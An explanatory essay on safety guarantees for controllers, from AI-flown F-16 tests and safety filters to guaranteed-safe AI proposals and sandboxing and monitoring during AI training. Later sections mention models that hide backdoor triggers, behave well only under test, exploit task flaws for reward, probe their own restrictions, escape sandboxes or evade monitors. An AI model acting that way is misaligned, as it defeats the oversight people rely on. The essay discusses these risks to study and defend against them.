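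In the Air Combat Evolution programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, machine-learning agents have flown the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, under supervision. Early agents had beaten human pilots five times out of five in simulation, but Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they were not yet trained to follow safety rules, including those that prevent damage to the jet. Real flights began in December 2022, and DARPA (2023) reported some differences from simulation but no major issues in the first of them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the agents flew 21 missions before their dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023.

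In those dogfights, the fallback was safety pilots on board who could disengage the agent independently. Edwards Air Force Base says they never had to. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other, nose to nose, at 1,200 mph. If that was the closing speed, the pilots would have had 1.1 seconds to avoid a collision. The same article reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the programme, so no single version has a long flight record. Because the pilots never disengaged the agent in the dogfights, those flights did not test this fallback.

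Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested an automatic fallback on the same aircraft in September 2024, with a human pilot in place of a learned policy. At every moment, their filter uses a model to simulate a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin h along it. The aircraft then receives the command

(1 − λ) · (pilot's command) + λ · (backup command), with λ = exp(−β·h)

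where β is a constant and h counts as zero if it is negative. Far from any limit, λ is near 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe region λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and load, and Singletary and colleagues report that their filter succeeded in all 14 tests. If the tests were independent, a failure rate of up to 19% would still be compatible with this result at 95% confidence. Their model treats the aircraft as a point mass and leaves out the wind, so the theorem behind the filter covers no disturbance. In one test, the filter limited the load to between 0.2 and 4 g by capping the command. In the model, the load cannot overshoot the cap, but the measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g.

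Neither programme shows an automatic fallback rescuing a learned controller on a full-size aircraft. Fisac and colleagues come closer with a small quadrotor that learned to fly while a safety controller repeatedly intervened. Learned policies do need such a fallback. Cofer (2023), of the aerospace company Collins, describes a formal check of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but it failed to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

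### Adding the two risks

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When it relies on a disturbance bound, it can split the risk in two. Every failure happens either in a run where the bound breaks or in one where it holds, so

P(failure) ≤ P(bound broken) + P(failure while the bound holds)

with both terms covering the same period. The proof concerns only the second term. On paper a hard guarantee makes that term zero, and in practice it contains software faults, broken hardware and mistakes in the proof. Physics, standards and operating envelopes all serve to reduce the first term.

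In an invented example, an automated car follows the safe-gap rule. During one hour of driving, the car in front brakes harder than the rule assumes with probability 10⁻⁵, and the automated car fails for some other reason with probability 10⁻⁹. The two probabilities add up to 1.0001 × 10⁻⁵. If a team spent years verifying the car's software and eliminated every failure of the second kind, the total would fall by 0.01%.

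The sum counts every broken bound as a failure, so it can greatly overestimate the risk. Over an hour in the Gaussian wind, a bound of 0.5 m makes the cart's first term practically 1, although heading for the line keeps the exit probability at 0.24%. A better estimate multiplies the first term by the chance that a broken bound leads to a failure. The car's gap is usually larger than the minimum, so if one case of hard braking in 100 causes a crash, its first term falls to 10⁻⁷. If a monitor with a working fallback prevents nine in ten of those crashes, the term falls to 10⁻⁸, which is still ten times the second term.

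Each of these factors needs its own evidence, and multiplying them is valid only if each is estimated for the cases that remain after the earlier factors are applied. On the runway with yellow lines, for example, the markings that confused the steering network were also new to its detector, so a detection rate measured on familiar runways would have overstated the protection.

The car's designer could also raise the assumed maximum braking of the car ahead from 8 to 10 m/s². This would add 11 m to the required gap at 108 km/h. If only one in a thousand hard-braking cars exceeds the new value, the first term drops to 10⁻⁸, even without counting the monitor's effect.

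### Whether the bound serves the proof

Critics suspect that designers often work backwards and assume whatever bound makes the proof succeed. The cart, for example, has an unlimited guarantee only for pushes of up to 0.5 m. A designer whose largest recorded push is 0.49 m has an incentive to stop recording, because more data might include a push above that limit.

The literature on automated driving partly acknowledges that its bounds are not purely estimates of how hard people brake. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) says that the RSS parameters set a balance between safety and usefulness that varies with local culture, which means the bounds are chosen partly to keep traffic flowing.

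Engineers reply that others can at least inspect a stated assumption. IEEE's working group argues that formal models bring transparency because others can verify them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof of the RSS rules for distance along the road, then derives monitors from the same formal model. These monitors measure how well a simulation agrees with the model and report counterexamples. A similar monitor on a real car could count how often the driver ahead brakes harder than assumed. A policy trained only to maximize reward also depends on assumptions about other drivers, but they are implicit in its training data, so an inspector has no number to check.

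The reply is convincing where somebody checks the assumptions. Anyone with flight recordings can compare them with the 56 ft/s in the gust rule, and any reader of Singletary and colleagues can see that their model leaves out wind. For car-following, an outsider cannot tell how often the bound fails without a published count of broken assumptions per hour of driving.

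## How far the guarantees reach real machines and general-purpose AI agents

A proof about a controller applies to a model, which consists of the dynamics f, the disturbance set W and the safe set. If the model leaves something out, the real machine can fail even though the proof is correct and every disturbance stays inside W. Enlarging W to cover the omission as another disturbance works in some cases, wastes motor power or track in others, and does not help in a few.

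In the cart examples that follow, the wind pushes the cart at most 0.3 m each second and the motor can move it 0.5 m, so in theory the cart can stay on its 2 m track forever.

### Sensing and timing

The proof assumes the controller knows the true state, but a real controller has only an estimate. Schoellig and colleagues note that many learning-based methods also assume the state can be measured directly. Counting sensor error as part of w can weaken the guarantee more than necessary. If the position sensor can be wrong by 0.25 m, adding that to the 0.30 m from wind gives 0.55 m, which is more than the motor can offset. The backward recursion then guarantees safety for only ten seconds.

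A better controller considers every position consistent with the sensor reading and picks a shift that keeps all of them on the track. If the cart might be at the edge, a shift of 0.3 m inward is enough, because the wind moves the cart while the sensor error affects only the estimate of its position. The error therefore requires more room on the track but no extra motor power. The guarantee holds indefinitely as long as the largest push and the largest sensor error add up to no more than 1 m.

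That requires an error bound that continues to hold over time. Suppose the cart starts from a known position and has no position sensor, so the controller adds up wheel movements that are each accurate to 1 cm. After 70 seconds the error can reach 0.7 m, and the guarantee no longer holds. If a camera fails to detect a person on the track, the estimated state has no variable for that person, so a bound on the error in the cart's position doesn't cover the mistake.

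The cart's equation also gives its position only once a second. Suppose the cart is at the edge, 1 m, at one reading. The motor then starts moving it inward at a steady 0.3 m/s, but all of that second's gust hits at the start and pushes the cart out to 1.3 m. The motor brings it back to 1 m by the next reading, so both readings satisfy the constraint even though the cart was outside the limit between them.

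The designer has to tighten the constraint here, because enlarging W doesn't help. Even with an assumed bound of 0.5 m, the whole track is a robust invariant set, so the cart may still be at the edge when the gust arrives. If the cart must be within 0.7 m of the line at every reading, a gust of 0.3 m can't take it off the track at any moment. This rules out 30% of the track at each reading. If the wind instead blew evenly through each second, the cart would move in a straight line between two safe positions, so it would also be safe between readings.

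Commands can also arrive late. Suppose the motor carries out each command one second after the controller sends it. The motor might then move 0.5 m one way when the controller wants it to move 0.5 m the other way. A designer who treats this difference as a disturbance has to allow for up to 1 m, which is too large for any guarantee to hold.

But the controller can add the pending commands to the state and predict where the cart will be when the next command takes effect. The only new uncertainty is the extra wind during the delay. Without a delay, the controller may aim up to 0.7 m from the line. This falls to 0.4 m with a delay of one second and 0.1 m with two. With three seconds, four pushes of 0.3 m can add up before a command takes effect, and no aim point is safe. Adding the pending commands to the state also makes the calculation larger. A drone with four motor commands and a delay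 of three steps gains 12 state variables, twice as many as exact reachability computations can handle in total.

A controller that solves an optimization problem at every step may fail to finish in time. If the cart's motor does nothing when that happens, the controller can prepare for a missed step by aiming within 0.4 m of the line. One push may then carry the cart to 0.7 m, and a second push, during the missed step, to 1 m. The motor then needs two successful steps to bring the aim point back within 0.4 m, so the guarantee holds only if the computer misses at most one step in any three. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of being missed, this condition is broken about once every six days.

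The designer is therefore assuming something about the computer as well as the wind. Tube model predictive control makes the assumption about the computer easier to meet, because when the optimizer finishes late, the controller can follow the rest of the old plan and apply the simple correcting rule, which takes almost no time to compute.

### Broken motors and missing hazards

A worn motor that delivers only 80% of each command falls short by up to 0.1 m. Counting this shortfall as a disturbance raises the disturbance bound to 0.4 m, and the guarantee still holds. It holds up to a loss of 40%, where full power only just offsets the wind, so counting wear as a disturbance doesn't reduce how much wear the cart can tolerate.

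A stronger motor doesn't help if the motor can stop completely. The shortfall can then equal the motor's full strength, so the combined disturbance is always 0.3 m larger than the motor can offset, however strong it is. Without a motor, the cart can leave the track in four seconds, so the designer has to add hardware. A second identical motor is enough if a broken motor simply stops. If a broken motor might instead run at full power in the wrong direction, it would cancel the second one, and the cart would need a third.

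The constraint can also leave out the real hazard. If someone rests a hand on the track 0.6 m from the line, the cart can crush it without violating the constraint. A larger W makes the controller more cautious about the ends of the track but does not protect the hand. Protecting it requires a new constraint, new state variables for the hand's position, and a new assumption about how fast people move. Similarly, the constraint in the experiments with a squatting humanoid concerned the height of the robot's base, so the robot could satisfy it while swinging an arm into a bystander.

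Reinforcement learning makes such omissions more dangerous, because training steers a policy towards whatever earns more reward within the constraint. If the cart earns reward each time it crosses the line and the constraint limits only its position, training will favour crossing at full speed.

### Testing a predicted failure rate on hardware

If these gaps matter in practice, a machine should fail more often than its certificate allows, and tests on the real machine can reveal this. A few runs can refute a certificate but can't confirm it. Suppose a certificate limits the probability of failure to 1% per run. If it is right, the chance of two or more failures in 14 independent runs is below 1%, so two failures would be strong evidence against the certificate, while no failures would support it only weakly.

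| Independent runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| about 30,000 | 0.01% |

The flight tests of the F-16 safety filter belong in the second row. The filter's model allowed no overshoot in the load, so the small overshoot measured in a single flight was enough to show that the model differed from the real aircraft.

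A certificate can also be too loose for a test to refute. Mestres and colleagues' four-legged robot had a success rate of four-fifths on its slippery ramp. That is far above the 12% guaranteed in their simulations, though it would fall far short of a 99% guarantee. The reader needs the predicted rate for the same ramp and the same number of steps to judge the theory by such a test.

Testing the assumptions takes much less time than testing the conclusion. A drone that compares its model with its motion 50 times a second collects 30,000 disturbance readings in ten minutes. If the designer assumed that 1% of disturbances exceed some level, about 300 readings should exceed it. A count above 350 would be good evidence that the assumption is wrong, if the readings are close to independent.

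However, this check misses some of the gaps. If the cart's sensor always shows a position 20 cm too far left, the error cancels when the controller subtracts one reading from the next, so the calculated pushes look normal. Detecting the error requires a second instrument, such as a camera beside the track. A log of pushes also wouldn't show the hand on the track.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

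A general-purpose AI agent, such as a language model that browses the web, writes programs and sends messages for its user, has no equation of motion. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless proposes a three-part approach to providing quantitative guarantees for AI systems, including highly autonomous ones.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, and it takes the place of f and W. It has to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, to which the designer assigns probabilities (such as a Gaussian wind), and Knightian uncertainty, to which the designer can't (such as a wind known only to stay below 0.3 m per second). The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, as the safe set does for a machine. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification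 according to the world model, and others can check this certificate.

The certificate may be a proof that covers every input or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation. They require the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification, and to over-approximate those effects where feasible. They want society to set the acceptable level of risk, ideally through collective deliberation.

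Dalrymple and colleagues justify this effort first by pointing to the limits of testing. OpenAI's staff and outside experts evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone who trains a model can also hide a trigger for bad behaviour that is cryptographically hard to find. A capable system might detect features that occur only in tests and behave well only while they are present. In each case, the test results look good but come from conditions that differ from the ones that matter. Dalrymple and colleagues add that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that conditions will change.

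A worst-case proof also covers an opponent who searches for the worst input. For the cart, this was mostly a convenience, since nobody chooses the wind to make the cart fail. The best reason to want a worst-case guarantee for an AI agent in particular is that people may search for its weaknesses, and the agent may look for weaknesses in its own restrictions if training has rewarded that.

Dalrymple and colleagues also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and advances in civil engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The example supports the use of theory, but a bridge engineer works with a handful of measurable loads and adds a margin for the rest. It is disputed whether anything similar is possible for an agent that deals with people.

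The proposal has gained some official recognition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but notes that suitable world models remain hard to build. It also describes a more modest option, in which researchers extract part of what a model has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code they can verify. It illustrates the limits of this option with the example of a physicist who could write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one she uses to recognize her mother's face.

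### When nobody can write down the state

Critics of the proposal focus on the world model. People have no agreed definition of the state of a company, a market or someone's beliefs, as they do for the cart, whose state is its position. When an agent sends an email, what happens next depends on what the recipient knows, wants and misunderstands. The disturbance includes every reply, every change to a website and every action by another program. New programs appear all the time, so even a complete list of variables would soon be out of date.

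Putting a bound on these disturbances would not be enough to limit the harm they can do. If messages can have at most 1,000 characters, the set of possible messages is finite and therefore compact, but it still contains every lie that fits into 1,000 characters. For the cart, half the push has half the effect, so a limit on size is also a limit on harm. Text has no such measure, since changing one letter turns "do not pay" into "do now pay", which means the opposite.

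Dalrymple and colleagues recommend over-approximating, which here would mean letting the world model include every way a recipient might react. If a recipient might do anything after any email, no email is certain to be harmless, and the verifier has to reject them all. The backward recursion had the same result for the cart when W was the whole space. To permit any emails, the designer has to rule out some reactions, which requires a theory of how people behave.

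The specification raises the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally, although theoretical proposals exist, and suggest using several specifications or a probability distribution over them. In *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan for a British research programme on such guarantees, Ammann suggests limiting how much the system raises the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. The system then isn't responsible for harm that would have occurred anyway. But to calculate the difference, a designer has to predict what people would do in both cases.

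Biology may be just as difficult. One hope for guaranteed safe AI is to prove that a given DNA sequence can't be used for harm. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that the biological modelling some proposals need is far beyond the state of the art, partly because about 40% of RNA is still unknown.

Supporters of formal guarantees reply that nobody has to verify an arbitrary system in an arbitrary setting. Engineers can design a system so that it can be verified, for example by giving a robot a simple safety filter instead of analysing its neural network. This is a good reply for systems whose effects pass through a few known channels. But restricting a general-purpose agent in this way removes much of the generality that makes it useful, and developers may prefer an unrestricted one. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* also makes this point, arguing that AI tools that help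 people write verified software are welcome but that building them instead of generally capable AI is uncompetitive.

### Narrow tasks behind a gate

For some tasks, the designer can limit the agent's actions instead of modelling every disturbance it might face. Suppose an agent can spend money only through a payment service that refuses any payment above £20 and any payment that would take the day's total above £100. The state is the amount already spent that day. The £100 limit holds whatever messages the agent receives, including ones written to deceive it, so the designer does not need to model the senders.

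The payment service works like a safety filter, and it has the same weakness as a filter with the wrong constraint, because the agent can still spend £15 on something dangerous. The limit also works only if the agent has no other way to pay.

In other tasks, the surroundings matter but have a state that engineers agree on. An agent that schedules batteries for an electricity grid affects quantities such as stored energy and frequency, and a single breakdown can remove no more supply than the largest power station produces. The bound fails if two stations break down together, but engineers can discuss that risk using data. Ammann lists grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design among the possible applications. For automated control, Ammann describes the arrangement engineers already use to defend a disturbance bound on a machine: a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup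 controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour.

AI could make such certificates easier to find. A proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be too hard to write by hand, but a second network can learn a function that plays the role of a barrier function, and a small trusted program can then check it. Checking is much easier than searching, so nobody has to trust the AI that did the search. As Ammann points out, trust then rests on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to examine.

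Work on these ideas continues, though with less emphasis on physical machines than its founders planned. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding *Safeguarded AI*, the programme behind Ammann's plan, with £59 million. David Dalrymple, the 2024 proposal's first author, launched the programme and now advises it. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs.

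Ammann, who now directs the programme, says ARIA made the new plan of May 2026 because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million intended for training specialized AI systems into tools for formal modelling and proof. It also cancelled a second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, but the first-round projects will run to their scheduled end. Writing down the state takes considerable work even in a narrow field. One of the teams, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

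The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including systems meant to contain AI agents. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools, as they mature, to physical systems.

Software suits formal proof better than most subjects because the state of a program is the contents of its memory. Ammann cites an earlier DARPA programme in which testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and verified components such as the core of an operating system withstood them. Proofs have required steeply more effort as software grows, and the new projects will test whether AI changes that. Success would be good evidence for verified containers and gates. It would be weaker evidence for the original proposal, which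 also requires a model of people that these software proofs do not need.

### Safety cases for AI training

Developers of the most capable AI systems have begun to borrow the safety case from other safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for such systems as being at an early stage. A safety case can contain a proof, but it can also rely on tests, inspections and expert judgement. A developer can therefore write a safety case for a general-purpose agent today, without a complete world model.

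OpenAI proposed guidelines in September 2026 for the reinforcement learning stage of training its most capable models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training includes not rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks. For containment, developers should use versions of the models in training to attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models train) and close the gaps they find. For monitoring, an automatic system should detect misaligned actions and pause training before those actions do harm.

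Containment plays the same role in this argument as a disturbance bound does in a proof. If nothing the model does can affect anything outside the sandbox, the developer doesn't need to know how people or other software would react. Instead of a difficult model of the world, the developer only needs a model of the sandbox's software and hardware. The risk, as for a machine with an assumed disturbance bound, is then that the containment fails or that something goes wrong while it holds.

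According to The Indian Express, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that new complexity at each level of AI capability makes them hard to write as rigorously as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage, so a developer who follows them still needs a separate argument for deployment, where the model is supposed to affect the outside world.

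In 2026, some evaluations of AI agents were not isolated in the way developers had assumed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that sandboxing alone isn't enough for highly capable models. By then the company had introduced safety cases into its process. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses several layers of protection. It relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain, and more on alignment and controls on the surrounding system once a model has wider access.

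Several safety layers help most when they fail for unrelated reasons. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components that each fail with probability 1/n. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 1/n². Three independent layers that each miss one attempt in a hundred would together miss one in a million. But a model skilled enough to find a flaw in a sandbox may also be better at hiding from a monitor, and then the combined rate could be much closer to one in a hundred. The developer can't calculate the combined rate from the separate rates, and so has to test the layers together against a model that is trying to defeat all of them.

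Such tests continue to find problems. OpenAI paused the training and internal use of its frontier models to add safeguards, then resumed both on 1 October 2026. Later that month, the journalist Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system.

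Developers can repair each sandbox vulnerability that testers find, but it is hard to estimate how many remain. If the cart goes a year without a push above 0.5 m, that is some evidence about the next year, as long as the wind doesn't change. A sandbox that has held for a year against one model gives weaker evidence that it will hold against the next model, which may find routes that the first could not.
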